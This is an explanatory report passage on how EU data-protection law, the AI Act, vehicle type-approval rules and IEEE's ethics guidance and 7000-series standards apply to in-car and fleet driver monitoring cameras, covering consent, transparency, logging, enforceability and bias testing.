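The chapter also recommends that systems always require an explicit opt-in before nudging people, which it describes as subtly changing their behaviour. Users should be able to check the facts behind a nudge and find out how, why and by whom they were nudged, which requires a log. Data on a person's emotional reaction to a nudge also need opt-in consent. A car that detects irritation and quietly switches to slower music would need the driver's agreement beforehand, even if no data left the vehicle.

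It is less clear whether the distraction warning is a nudge. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) records that IEEE's project on ethical nudging, P7008, defined nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" that aim to influence behaviour or emotions. A chime that makes a driver look up fits that wording. If the warning is a nudge, an opt-in would conflict with EU law, under which the warning switches on every time the driver starts the car.

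The opt-in rule is better read as not covering the warning. A loud chime with an obvious purpose is not subtle, and it also protects cyclists and pedestrians, who have no say in whether the driver opts in. A system that gradually learned which sounds influence a particular driver would be much closer to what the chapter describes.

The chapter accepts some deception that benefits the person deceived, if an external authority has certified the designer's justification. A car that overstated a driver's drowsiness score to persuade them to take a break might benefit the driver, but no authority certifies such justifications for cars, and drivers who discovered the deception might stop believing accurate warnings.

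For workplaces, the book recommends that workers should not always have to interact through affective systems, and that organisations limit the amount and age of the data they hold about individuals. A fleet manager should therefore talk to a tired driver in person instead of relying on automatic messages, and should delete old alerts.

### Terms set by the driver

The chapter on personal data and individual agency says that complying with laws such as the GDPR is not enough, because people accept terms they have not understood. It recommends that everyone be able to set their own terms in machine-readable form, have a software agent that applies them, and use trusted services to control what they reveal about their identity.

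In a taxi, a passenger's phone could broadcast over Bluetooth that its owner refuses video and sound recording. The car would read the message and crop the passenger out of the picture, or the phone would warn its owner that the car does not comply. This would help with obtaining consent from passengers and second drivers. The passenger would not have to read a notice, and the same terms would apply in every car.

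The idea would require a common format for the terms that cars could read, which IEEE set out to develop in project P7012. A phone that constantly broadcasts its owner's preferences can also make the owner easier to track. The book acknowledges that companies may ignore the terms and suggests logging the time and place of each broadcast as a form of peaceful protest, but that log would record the passenger's movements. People without a phone would have no protection unless the camera was set not to record them by default.

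The recommendation on identity is more practical. The book proposes services that confirm a single fact, such as that a person is over 18, without revealing their identity. A rental car could use such a service to confirm that the driver holds a valid licence and a current booking, without a face template.

The book also distinguishes individual from aggregated data, using the example of a travel card. A transport operator should not use the card to infer a passenger's preferences, but may use combined journey data for scheduling and maintenance if it deletes the individual records. A haulier could similarly use fatigue alerts to identify dangerous routes and shift times, then delete the drivers' names. This use would be close to the group statistics that CNIL allows.

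Ethically Aligned Design recommends holding children's data from schools and smart toys in escrow and barring its commercial use until the child is old enough to decide. Under the same rule, a carmaker would have to wait eleven years before training its software on cabin video of a seven-year-old, so deleting the video would be simpler.

### Standards that followed the book

The 2019 edition listed 14 standards projects, P7000 to P7013 (the "P" stands for project). Six of the seven standards below come from that list, and IEEE has since published them. It added the seventh, 7014, later.

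| Standard | Subject | What a driver-monitoring team would do |
|---|---|---|
| 7000 (2021) | Ethical concerns in design | Find out what drivers and others value, and turn it into requirements |
| 7001 (2021) | Transparency | Choose and test a level of transparency for each audience |
| 7002 (2022) | Data privacy process | Build privacy checks into every stage of development |
| 7003 (2024) | Algorithmic bias | Document whom errors could disadvantage, then test for it |
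| 7005 (2021) | Employers' handling of worker data | Set open rules for collecting, sharing and deleting alerts |
| 7010 (2020) | Well-being | Measure how the system affects drivers' lives |
| 7014 (2024) | Emulated empathy | Examine the ethics of inferring a driver's state and responding to it |

Six of the seven standards mainly prescribe a process. A team that follows IEEE 7000 describes the product and its setting, asks the people affected what they value, ranks the answers and derives requirements from them. Truck drivers might say that they value resting unobserved. The team could then require that the camera record nothing while the truck is parked, choose a shutter that closes when the engine stops, and test it at 100 stops. The standard does not determine which values should take priority, and a team could follow it carefully and still produce a camera that misses most microsleeps.

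IEEE 7002 covers products that use the personal data of customers, employees or other outside users, so it fits both private cars and fleets. IEEE 7003 resembles the AI Act's duty to look for bias, but carmakers can apply it to the compulsory warnings, which the Act's duty does not cover. IEEE 7005 is the most useful for a haulier because it concerns the employer's conduct, not the camera's design.

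IEEE 7014 covers cognitive as well as emotional states, so its scope is wider than that of the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition. It clearly covers a cabin that adjusts music to the driver's mood. It arguably also covers an attention monitor, although the AI Act does not treat distraction as an emotion.

The transparency standard relates most closely to vehicles. IEEE's committee on intelligent transport sponsored it, and IEEE (2022) lists it as active. The OECD's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* lists vehicles with automated driving systems among the products the standard covers. IEEE can make a standard inactive if nobody revises it within ten years, so 7010, the oldest of the seven, will be due for revision by 2030.

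No published work appears to have applied *Ethically Aligned Design* or any of these standards to a driver monitoring system. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, cites several of the drafts, and *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, cites 7001, 7003 and 7010, but neither tests a cabin camera. Winfield and colleagues illustrate 7001 with fictional systems.

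### A distraction warning on the transparency scale

The draft of IEEE 7001 defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a decision, in a form the recipient can understand. A coffee-cup symbol on the dashboard hardly meets this definition, because it shows that the system has classified the driver as tired but not why.

The standard has a transparency scale from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. According to Winfield and colleagues, level 1 reflects what people can expect from a well-designed system today, while some higher levels need technology that researchers are still developing. A system reaches a level only if it demonstrably has the required property. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that a team can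 use the scale to assess an existing product or set requirements for a new one.

The table applies this approach to a distraction warning. The steps are an illustration and do not reproduce the standard's own definitions.

| Level | Driver | Accident investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hears a chime without explanation | Finds no record of the system |
| 1 | Can read in the manual when the car warns and when it may fail | Can see whether the system was on and working |
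| 2 | Can rehearse typical warnings in an interactive demonstration | Can see the time of each warning |
| 3 | Can ask why the last warning sounded | Can also see where the driver was looking and for how long |
| 4 | Can ask what the car would do in a given situation | Can also see which time limit the system applied and why |
| 5 | Receives explanations that adapt to the situation | Can also reconstruct the whole sequence with the supplier's tools |

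Levels 3 and 4 are the most useful for the driver. At level 3, the car might explain that the driver looked at their lap for 3.5 seconds at 62 km/h. At level 4, a driver could learn that the car would not warn about a phone held up against the windscreen. Level 5 is a poor target while the car is moving, because a stream of explanations would distract the driver.

Level 3 also requires the car to store the reason for a warning until the driver asks about it. This is hard to reconcile with the closed-loop rule, since the system does not need the reason to function. Displaying the reason with the warning would be simpler and require no further storage.

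Higher-level records can help an investigator determine whether the system had a defect. Suppose a car travelling at 90 km/h hits a queue of traffic, and a level 2 record shows a warning at the moment of impact. The driver may have looked down 3.5 seconds earlier, in which case the car warned them on time. Or the driver may have looked down five seconds earlier, and the car may have applied the extended limit for difficult conditions. At that speed, the car travels 37.5 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. Only a level 4 record would show which limit the car applied and whether conditions justified it. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* makes the same criticism of event data recorders in driverless cars, which showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

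A level 4 record does not need to contain images. Ten readings a second for the last 30 seconds, at eight bytes each, would take up 2.4 kilobytes. Because of the closed-loop rule, however, a compulsory distraction warning can hardly get beyond level 1 for investigators, which only requires technical information about the system. The rule does not cover availability monitors, whose logs of takeover requests put them nearer level 2.

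The remaining audiences need different information. Passengers should learn that a camera is present and what it records. Certifiers need test documents and, at higher levels, the source code and details of the training data. Lawyers may want to know whether the supplier carried out an ethical risk assessment.

### Measuring well-being

IEEE's guidance differs most from EU law in asking for measurements of whether a system improves people's lives. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to address risks to health, which may include illness caused by stress, but neither it nor the GDPR requires anyone to find out whether monitored drivers are better or worse off. *Ethically Aligned Design* recommends choosing the measures with the people affected, collecting the data only with their consent and tracking the effects throughout the system's life. IEEE 7010 sets out a procedure for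 this, but as a recommended practice it is less strict than the other six.

A haulier could fit cameras at some depots first and ask drivers at all depots to rate their stress from 0 to 10, once before the change and again six months later. The estimated effect is:

(change at depots with cameras) − (change at depots without cameras)

In an invented example, stress rises from 4.1 to 4.9 at the depots with cameras and from 4.0 to 4.3 at the others, so the effect is 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5 points. Without the comparison, the haulier would blame the cameras for the whole 0.8-point increase, although part of it may come from a busy season. The survey should be anonymous, and a union or works council should run it, because drivers who expect their manager to read the answers may not admit to stress.

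The book does not specify how many prevented crashes would justify half a point more stress. It warns that governments and companies can misuse well-being figures to excuse human rights violations, so a good average score would not make it acceptable to film drivers in their bunks. It also recommends that creators be ready to change or withdraw a technology that reduces well-being as the affected people define it. Before deciding whether to remove the cameras, the haulier could keep the alarm in the cab, end the manager's access to the alerts and repeat the survey.

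## What force the IEEE guidance has

A rule is enforceable if it creates a binding duty, somebody can check compliance, somebody can complain, and a breach leads to a sanction. The GDPR meets all four conditions for a fleet camera, since the employer has duties, drivers can complain, and the data-protection authority can inspect and fine the employer. *Ethically Aligned Design* meets none of them. Some of the IEEE standards that followed the book are specific enough for somebody to check compliance, and a company can bind itself to them by contract or by advertising that it follows them.

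### The four conditions

Ethically Aligned Design creates no legal duty, because it consists of recommendations and the IEEE cannot make law. Compliance would also be hard to check. An inspector could not decide whether a carmaker had made drivers' well-being a primary measure of success, because the book sets no threshold and does not list the records a company should keep.

Drivers have no body to complain to about a breach of Ethically Aligned Design. IEEE can censure, suspend or expel members who break its separate Code of Ethics, but that procedure applies to individual engineers, not carmakers. An expelled engineer could also go on designing cabin cameras, because the work does not require IEEE membership.

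The IEEE standards are voluntary too, but an auditor can check compliance with some of them. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concluded that verifying this for IEEE 7000 is unproblematic because the standard specifies the necessary evidence in detail. An auditor of a truck camera could ask whom the team consulted and which technical requirement followed from each value drivers named.

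| Condition | *Ethically Aligned Design* | IEEE 7000 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | None | Only if the company promises to follow it |
| Someone who can check | Nobody | An auditor, using the records the standard requires |
| Someone who can complain | Nobody | Whoever received the promise |
| Sanction | Bad publicity at most | Whatever the contract or consumer law provides |

### Why IEEE documents give no presumption of compliance

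Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system complies with the Act's requirements if it follows harmonised standards that cover them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) determines which documents can have this effect. A harmonised standard comes about in four steps:

1. The Commission sends a request, with a deadline, to a European standardisation organisation. The regulation recognises three: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
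2. The organisation has one month to say whether it accepts. Only representatives of national standards bodies may take that decision or vote to adopt the standard.
3. The Commission and the organisation assess whether the finished text meets the request.
4. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

IEEE cannot receive such a request. The regulation also does not count it as an international standardisation body, a term that covers only ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. IEEE 7001 is therefore a technical specification under the regulation, not a standard, however many companies use it.

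For example, following IEEE 7014, the standard on emulated empathy, would not exempt a supplier of software that infers drivers' moods from the AI Act's independent assessment.

Article 40 does not apply to the compulsory distraction warning at all, because the AI Act leaves that system almost entirely to vehicle law.

Under the GDPR, a controller may use a voluntary code of conduct or certification as evidence of compliance only if it has been officially approved. IEEE 7002, a privacy standard, is not an approved code of conduct or certification.

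IEEE's text could still gain legal effect indirectly. If harmonised standards are late or inadequate, the Commission may write its own common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act, and a recital encourages it to cooperate with international standardisation bodies (Springlex, 2024). The Commission could, for example, adapt passages on bias from IEEE 7003. A supplier would then have to follow the Commission's document, not just the IEEE original, to benefit from the presumption of conformity.

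### The proposal to admit other standards bodies

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), it would let other standards organisations contribute where needs are urgent or highly specialised, and it aims to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. A commentary from the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), explains that the Commission could send its requests to bodies beyond the three European ones. IEEE would be a plausible candidate.

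The change would not give legal force to what IEEE has already published. IEEE would have to be chosen for a particular request and then write a text that met it. A harmonised standard has to be precise enough for suppliers to show that they comply with it, so *Ethically Aligned Design* would be a poor basis for one.

Industry is divided on how open the system should be. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe and criticises the current rules for adapting too little to software. The industry association Orgalim wants to keep the number of European standardisation organisations the same because it fears that more would dilute industry's contribution. Parliament and the Council must still approve the proposal. In December, organisations were still publishing positions on it, including Small Business Standards'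 *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

### The Joint Research Centre's analysis

Soler Garrido and colleagues examined how well IEEE's documents would support the AI Act, which was still a draft when their report appeared in January 2023. They reviewed five standards or drafts and three sets of certification criteria. Two experts read each document separately, then agreed on a score from 0 to 1 for each requirement it covered. The score is roughly breadth of coverage multiplied by depth, so 1 means the document covers the requirement fully and in the right detail.

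The experts considered three documents particularly relevant. A dash in the table means they did not score the document on that requirement because its coverage was minor.

| Requirement in the AI Act | IEEE 7000 (ethical design) | P7001 (transparency) | P7003 (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 |
| Data governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 |
| Record-keeping | – | 0.75 | – |
| Transparency | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
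| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 |

A supplier that followed all three would get the most help with logs and the least with accuracy, which is the main problem for a camera that has to recognise a sleeping driver. The highest score for accuracy among the eight documents was 0.50, for a standard on evaluating deep learning. The scores are expert judgements, and the report advises readers not to rely on them alone.

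IEEE 7000 is useful for turning ethical concerns into product requirements, but it mainly covers the early stages of design, while the AI Act's risk management covers a product's whole life. Because the standard lets the team decide which values to prioritize, a fleet-camera supplier could favor its customers' wish for detailed driver rankings and neglect the risks to drivers' rights that the AI Act addresses.

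The draft of IEEE 7001 gives valuable detail on recording a system's inputs, outputs and decisions. However, it uses terms such as "appropriate" that two assessors could interpret differently. It also gives little detail on how a person can intervene in a system or stop it, which human oversight of a fleet camera requires.

The bias standard was unfinished at the time and offered too little guidance on choosing metrics and thresholds, though this may not be true of the final version. The experts also found IEEE 7010, on well-being, better suited to measuring trends across many users than to finding faults in a particular product. For example, a survey could measure trends in drivers' stress, but it would not show that a camera misses microsleeps.

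Soler Garrido and colleagues recommended that European standards bodies draw on the IEEE texts and adapt them. A follow-up report, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), found that dedicated European standards were already due to fill many of the remaining gaps. For the AI Act, IEEE's documents are therefore more likely to serve as source material than as standards that suppliers can cite on their own.

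### CertifAIEd and adoption by ISO

IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, adds an outside check that Ethically Aligned Design lacks. It grew out of criteria on accountability, transparency and bias that IEEE completed in 2019. An analysis of a product's possible harms and benefits determines which criteria apply. The company then documents its case, and an assessor can pass it, fail it or recommend improvements. The City of Vienna was an early recipient of the mark.

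A camera supplier could use the certificate to reassure hauliers, but it would not replace the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires. When the Joint Research Centre reviewed the criteria, its experts found about half of those on accountability repetitive, abstract or not directly applicable to the Act's high-risk requirements. They also warned that transparency scores could depend largely on the individual assessor. They had not reviewed the full certification process, which IEEE released later and which may address some of these problems.

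Adoption by ISO and IEC would raise a document's legal status. They were adopting IEEE 7000 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 when the Joint Research Centre reported. Under the regulation, a standard adopted by ISO or IEC counts as an international standard, and existing agreements make it easier for CEN and CENELEC to adopt it too. Even then, the presumption of compliance would depend on a request from the Commission and publication in the Official Journal.

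### Contracts and public tenders

Voluntary guidance becomes binding when a company promises in a contract to follow it. The car industry already relies heavily on such contracts. BMW, Ford and Volkswagen, among others, require suppliers to be certified under IATF 16949, a voluntary quality-management standard, and a supplier that loses its certificate can lose its orders.

A haulier could use the same method with a camera supplier, but the contract's wording would matter. A court would find it almost impossible to enforce a promise to "respect *Ethically Aligned Design*", because it could not easily identify a breach. It could much more easily enforce a promise to carry out the bias tests in IEEE 7003 and hand over false-alarm rates for drivers with and without glasses. A union could also negotiate an agreement that commits the employer to IEEE 7005, which covers workers' data.

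A city that buys buses can put ethical requirements in its tender, within limits set by EU procurement law. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled on a Dutch province's tender for coffee machines, which had called for products with the Max Havelaar fair-trade label and an organic label. It held that a buyer could use the criteria behind an ecolabel but could not demand the label itself. The 2014 procurement directive now lets buyers require a label if, among other conditions, its criteria are objectively verifiable and the buyer accepts equivalent labels.

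CertifAIEd might not meet the condition on verifiable criteria if assessors still have as much discretion as the Joint Research Centre feared. It would be safer for the city to describe the result it wants in the tender, such as a camera that stores no images while the bus is parked, and test for it.

### Negligence and false advertising

After a crash, an injured person might argue that a careful manufacturer would have followed IEEE's guidance. Courts can consider voluntary standards when deciding what reasonable care required, but they usually look for evidence that people in the field accept them. In a German case, for example, a driver opened her car door in front of a cyclist, who suffered head injuries, and a lower court cut the cyclist's damages by 20% because she had not worn a helmet. The Federal Court of Justice restored the full claim in 2014. The law did not require helmets,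 and only 11% of cyclists in towns wore one in 2011, the year of the accident, so there was no general conviction that they were necessary.

By that reasoning, a claimant would currently have little success relying on *Ethically Aligned Design*, because there is no sign that carmakers generally apply it to driver monitoring. A claim against a carmaker that skipped the bias tests would be stronger if several large competitors had adopted IEEE 7003.

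The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also gives more weight to binding rules. Courts must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage suffered. Ignoring voluntary guidance does not trigger this presumption.

Consumer law applies if a company falsely advertises that it follows the guidance. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a code of conduct can be misleading if the company publicly made a firm, verifiable commitment to follow it and the claim is likely to influence buyers. A slogan such as "designed with ethics in mind" is probably too vague to be verifiable. The directive also bans displaying a quality mark without authorisation, which would cover a carmaker that falsely displayed the CertifAIEd mark.

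In 2016 Italy's competition authority used these rules to fine Volkswagen €5 million for selling diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests while advertising their environmental qualities. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a final penalty in Germany for the same conduct could bar the Italian fine. The directive protects consumers, so a haulier misled by a camera supplier would have to rely on its contract or on national rules about misleading advertising between businesses.

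### Do ethics codes change what developers do?

In most of these situations nobody will enforce the guidance, so its effect depends on whether engineers change their decisions after reading it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told 90 participants that the company had strong ethical standards, and told the other 78 that its culture was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version of it.

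All participants then responded to 11 scenarios, such as collecting user data or taking code home. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. Excluding the two students who had apparently not read it properly did not change the result.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. In the scenario on user data, the closest to driver monitoring, 37 of the 90 people in the control group chose the first action, compared with 23 of the 78 who saw the code. The difference, with students and professionals combined, is:

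37/90 − 23/78 ≈ 41% − 29% ≈ 12 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 26 points, so the code may have had no effect or a fairly large one. The experiment measured what people said they would do after a single reading, not the effect of a months-long process such as the one in IEEE 7000.

One result suggests that concrete cases may work better than principles. A scenario about software that evades tests resembled the Volkswagen scandal, which 19 students mentioned afterwards. None of those 19 said they would write the software, while some of the other students said they would (p = 0.013). The researchers did not control which students knew about the scandal, so those who recognised it may have been more interested in ethics. Training for camera engineers could still use real cases, such as a manager who used fatigue clips to punish drivers.

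Research on other professions is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. A 2010 meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, covering more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions in organisations, helps explain the difference. Having a code had no detectable effect after controlling for other features of the organisation, while enforcing it was associated with fewer unethical choices. This evidence is largely correlational, but it suggests that a carmaker should expect little change if it adopts IEEE's guidance without checking whether its teams follow it.

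Similarly, a 2020 survey of 211 software companies by Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues found a gap between AI ethics research and industrial practice. The survey cannot show whether the companies would have behaved worse without guidance.

### Critics and defenders of soft guidance

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that AI developers cannot simply copy the ethics of medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a long professional tradition, proven ways to turn principles into practice, and legal accountability. AI development largely lacks these. For example, an engineer at a cabin camera supplier works for a company whose customers are carmakers and hauliers, and owes no professional duty to the driver. A doctor who betrays a patient can lose the right to practise, but software engineers generally need no licence.

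Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 sets of guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020). He found that accountability, privacy and fairness appeared in about 80% of them, and suggested that they are popular partly because they are easier to address with technical solutions. He also objected that guidelines have no means of enforcement and that companies can use them to persuade legislators that binding rules are unnecessary. The objection about persuading legislators is more serious, because guidance that delays a law can leave drivers worse off than no guidance.

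Defenders of soft guidance reply that it appears sooner than law, and IEEE's first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* did appear more than four years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. But this advantage largely disappears when general advice must become a testable standard. IEEE 7003 was already a listed project in the 2019 edition and appeared five years later, not much faster than the European average of six years.

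A carmaker can also apply the same non-binding IEEE process to a camera it sells in Germany, the United States and India, whereas the closed-loop rule protects only drivers of vehicles approved under EU law. The guidance is therefore most useful in countries with weak privacy law, although companies there have the least legal pressure to follow it.

There is some evidence that non-binding guidance shapes later law. A recital of the AI Act refers to the seven principles in the non-binding ethics guidelines that the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. Those guidelines mention IEEE's P7000 series as an example of useful standards. It is harder to show that *Ethically Aligned Design* itself changed the Act. Several of the IEEE documents that match the Act's requirements predate the Commission's proposal, but both could have drawn on the same earlier ideas about transparency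 and bias.

Hagendorff's worry about delay has not come true for driver monitoring in the EU, where legislators adopted the closed-loop rule the same year IEEE published its book. The risk is greater for matters that EU law still leaves open, such as the stress of being monitored or whether the compulsory warnings are equally accurate for all drivers. If carmakers cite voluntary IEEE standards as a reason not to regulate these matters, legislators should ask for test results and audit reports, because a statement of support for the standards doesn't show that anyone follows them.

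## The three frameworks applied to the same camera

A carmaker and a fleet supplier can have very different legal duties even when they use the same infrared camera, face-tracking software and training data. *InCarEmo* (2026) presents a collection of colour and infrared video, cabin sound and dialogue that developers can use to train software to recognise emotion, fatigue or distraction. In a truck cab, software trained on these recordings to recognise emotion may be illegal, while software trained on them to recognise fatigue is not.

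| Installation | AI Act tier | Likely GDPR basis | Main IEEE demand | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory warning in a private car | High-risk, but left to vehicle law | Legal obligation | Publish evidence that it works | Type-approval authority |
| Cabin clips sent to the carmaker | None for the upload itself | Consent | Give drivers control over sharing | Data-protection authority |
| Fleet camera that reports on drivers | High-risk from December 2027 | Legitimate interest | Set open rules for workers' data | Data-protection and market surveillance authorities |
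| Mood-sensing cabin | High-risk from December 2027, prohibited for workers | Consent, or contract if ordered | Ask before influencing the driver | Data-protection and market surveillance authorities |
| Availability monitor | High-risk, but left to vehicle law | Legal obligation for the log | Record the reason for each takeover request | Type-approval authority |

The enforcers in the last column supervise the legal duties. Nobody enforces the IEEE demands unless a company has promised to meet them.

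### The same glance in each installation

Suppose a driver travelling at 90 km/h looks down at their lap for four seconds, while the car covers 100 metres. The camera captures the same images in every installation.

In a private car with only the compulsory warning, the chime sounds after 3.5 seconds and the system deletes the gaze angles. The AI Act adds almost no duties, and the GDPR has little left to regulate while the closed loop works. Most of the rules come from vehicle law, but the European Commission's annexes make compliance with EU data-protection law one of the technical requirements for the warning. A carmaker whose warning unlawfully sent gaze data to a server would therefore breach the type-approval rules as well as the GDPR. In principle, an approval authority could act on a data-protection authority's finding and stop new cars of that type from being registered, which would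 cost the carmaker far more than a typical fine.

If the carmaker also uploads a clip of the glance to a server, perhaps because the software could not tell whether the driver was looking at their lap or at the instruments, it needs consent from everyone in the picture. The carmaker could upload only the facial landmarks instead, but *TriDrive* (2026), a study that recorded people during ordinary driving, warns that such derived data still carry some privacy risk. The landmarks show how a particular person's face moves, and the ePrivacy consent rule covers them too. If a supplier uses the clip to train a high-risk fleet camera, the AI Act requires the supplier to document where the clip came from and why the carmaker collected it.

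In a truck, the same four seconds may become an entry that reads "phone use", with the driver's name and the time. Most of the duties under the GDPR and the AI Act then apply, and the supplier can change them further by adding a single label, which could even move the product into a different legal category. "Phone use" may point to an offence, a long series of "drowsy" entries may reveal an illness, and "irritable" is prohibited unless a narrow exception applies. The duties also depend on the country. In her 2025 letter, Talus wrote that specific national rules make it harder to treat vehicle cameras consistently across the EU.

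A mood-sensing system may analyse the driver's mouth and eyebrows rather than where the driver is looking. In a private car, the AI Act classifies this system as high-risk, although a wrong estimate only results in unsuitable music. If an employer provides the car, the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work may apply. Ethically Aligned Design also addresses attempts to change the driver's mood, which a driver has not necessarily agreed to by consenting under GDPR to have it estimated.

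While an automated car is driving itself, the driver may look at their lap for four seconds or much longer. The availability monitor checks only whether the driver could take over. If the driver cannot, the car makes what *Driver-Net* (2025) calls a minimum-risk manoeuvre and stops in a safe place. The car records takeover requests but not glances.

### Work that counts under more than one framework

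A company can often use one document, test or design decision to meet duties under several frameworks. Some work looks transferable but is not.

| Piece of work | Where it counts | Where it only seems to count |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to drivers before first use | GDPR, and the AI Act's duty to inform workers | IEEE's call to explain individual alerts |
| Immediate deletion of images | Closed-loop rule and GDPR data minimisation | AI Act logs for fleet cameras |
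| GDPR impact assessment | Parts of the AI Act's fundamental-rights assessment | The supplier's own risk management |
| Test on a representative sample of drivers | Type approval | The AI Act's search for bias between groups |
| Driver's consent | GDPR basis for clips, and IEEE's opt-in | The AI Act's tiers and prohibitions |

Consent can make an upload lawful under the GDPR, but the AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions has no exception for drivers who consent. Consent also does not change which data leave the car, and Pape, Bkakria and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOPSY*, a project on privacy engineering for cars, say that obtaining it does not make a system more privacy-friendly.

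A haulier can inform its drivers under the GDPR and the AI Act in a single notice, as long as the workers' representatives also receive it before the camera goes into use. The supplier's instructions do not replace this notice, because under the AI Act they are meant for the haulier and a driver may never see them. Private cars have a similar problem. The European Commission's annexes require carmakers to tell drivers about conditions in which the distraction warning works poorly, but a passage in the manual is enough, and it need not mention personal data.

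Information duties are also awkward to meet in a moving car. Shahlaei and Berente (2024) point out in *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* that the GDPR's duties suit fairly static data, while a car processes a continuous stream. A driver cannot read a new notice every few minutes. The sensible arrangement is a full notice at first use, a symbol while the camera is running, and details on request when the car is parked. A notice written in advance cannot cover why a particular alert sounded, so that needs a separate explanation.

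Impact assessments fit together best for a public bus company. The supplier's instructions must state the camera's accuracy and known weaknesses. Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires the company to use that information in its GDPR impact assessment, and the company can then reuse parts of the GDPR assessment in its fundamental-rights assessment. The European Union's 2026 amendments also require the AI Office to prepare a questionnaire with room for such cross-references. The company can therefore use the false-alarm rate for drivers with glasses from the supplier's test report in both assessments without anyone repeating the test.

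A bus company can rarely check its supplier's figures, so an error in them can pass through both assessments. The company still has to add matters that a GDPR assessment may leave out, such as complaint procedures.

Type-approval evidence does not fit into this sequence. According to *Shift-left Evidence Loop for DCAS × EU AI Act in Automotive*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, many teams prepare approval evidence and AI governance separately and reconcile them late, so the same gaps in traceability and logging recur. The post concerns driver assistance and offers no data, but a company that sells one detector to carmakers and fleets could easily make the same mistake. It could avoid some duplication by running one test for each software version and reporting the results by driver group.

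Reporting by group matters because a shared alarm threshold can affect groups differently. Qiu and colleagues found that the calibration of their driver monitor still drifted when they evaluated the worst-off groups. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a system gives alert drivers a drowsiness score and sounds an alarm above 0.50. The scores average 0.30 in one group and 0.36 in another, and in both groups they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. The false-alarm rates are:

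P(Z > (0.50 − 0.30) ÷ 0.10) = P(Z > 2.0) ≈ 2.3%

P(Z > (0.50 − 0.36) ÷ 0.10) = P(Z > 1.4) ≈ 8.1%

The groups' average scores are close, but the second group gets 3.5 times as many false alarms.

### Deletion against logs and crash investigation

The closed-loop rule requires deletion, the AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, and IEEE's transparency standard favours detailed records for accident investigators. The closed-loop rule and the AI Act do not currently conflict over the compulsory warnings, because the Act's logging duty does not apply to them. Without such records, investigators may be unable to establish whether a driver ignored a warning or never received one.

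Event data recorders may offer a solution. For heavy vehicles, the European Commission has adopted UN Regulation No 169, which specifies what data a recorder captures, how it stores them and when it overwrites them. A recorder could store one more entry showing whether the distraction warning was on and when it last sounded, without any image or gaze angle. It is unclear whether the closed-loop rule allows the warning system to send even this entry to the recorder, so the Commission should clarify this in a delegated act.

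Drivers might object that such an entry could incriminate them, since a driver whom the car warned two seconds before a crash would find it harder to deny having looked away. The entry could also help a driver by showing that the system was on and gave no warning, and it would reveal far less than the video that some fleet cameras save.

The conflict does arise for fleet cameras, although the AI Act eases it by letting data-protection law override its six-month minimum for keeping logs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) gives an ordinary logging plan for an automotive system that detects attacks. It proposes logging detections, the explanations shown to reviewers and any use of fallback modes, storing these logs in the carmaker's backend and setting retention periods. A camera supplier should not copy this plan unchanged, because a fatigue camera's detections concern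 a person at work rather than the vehicle's systems.

The supplier could instead separate technical records from records about drivers. The technical log would contain software versions, blocked lenses and image quality, and the haulier could keep it for six months or longer. A second log would record alerts under a code instead of the driver's name, and the system would delete each alert once a reviewer had dealt with it, unless the driver disputed it. French hauliers normally could not keep the alert log, given CNIL's position on storing alert times.

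### Bias testing against data minimisation

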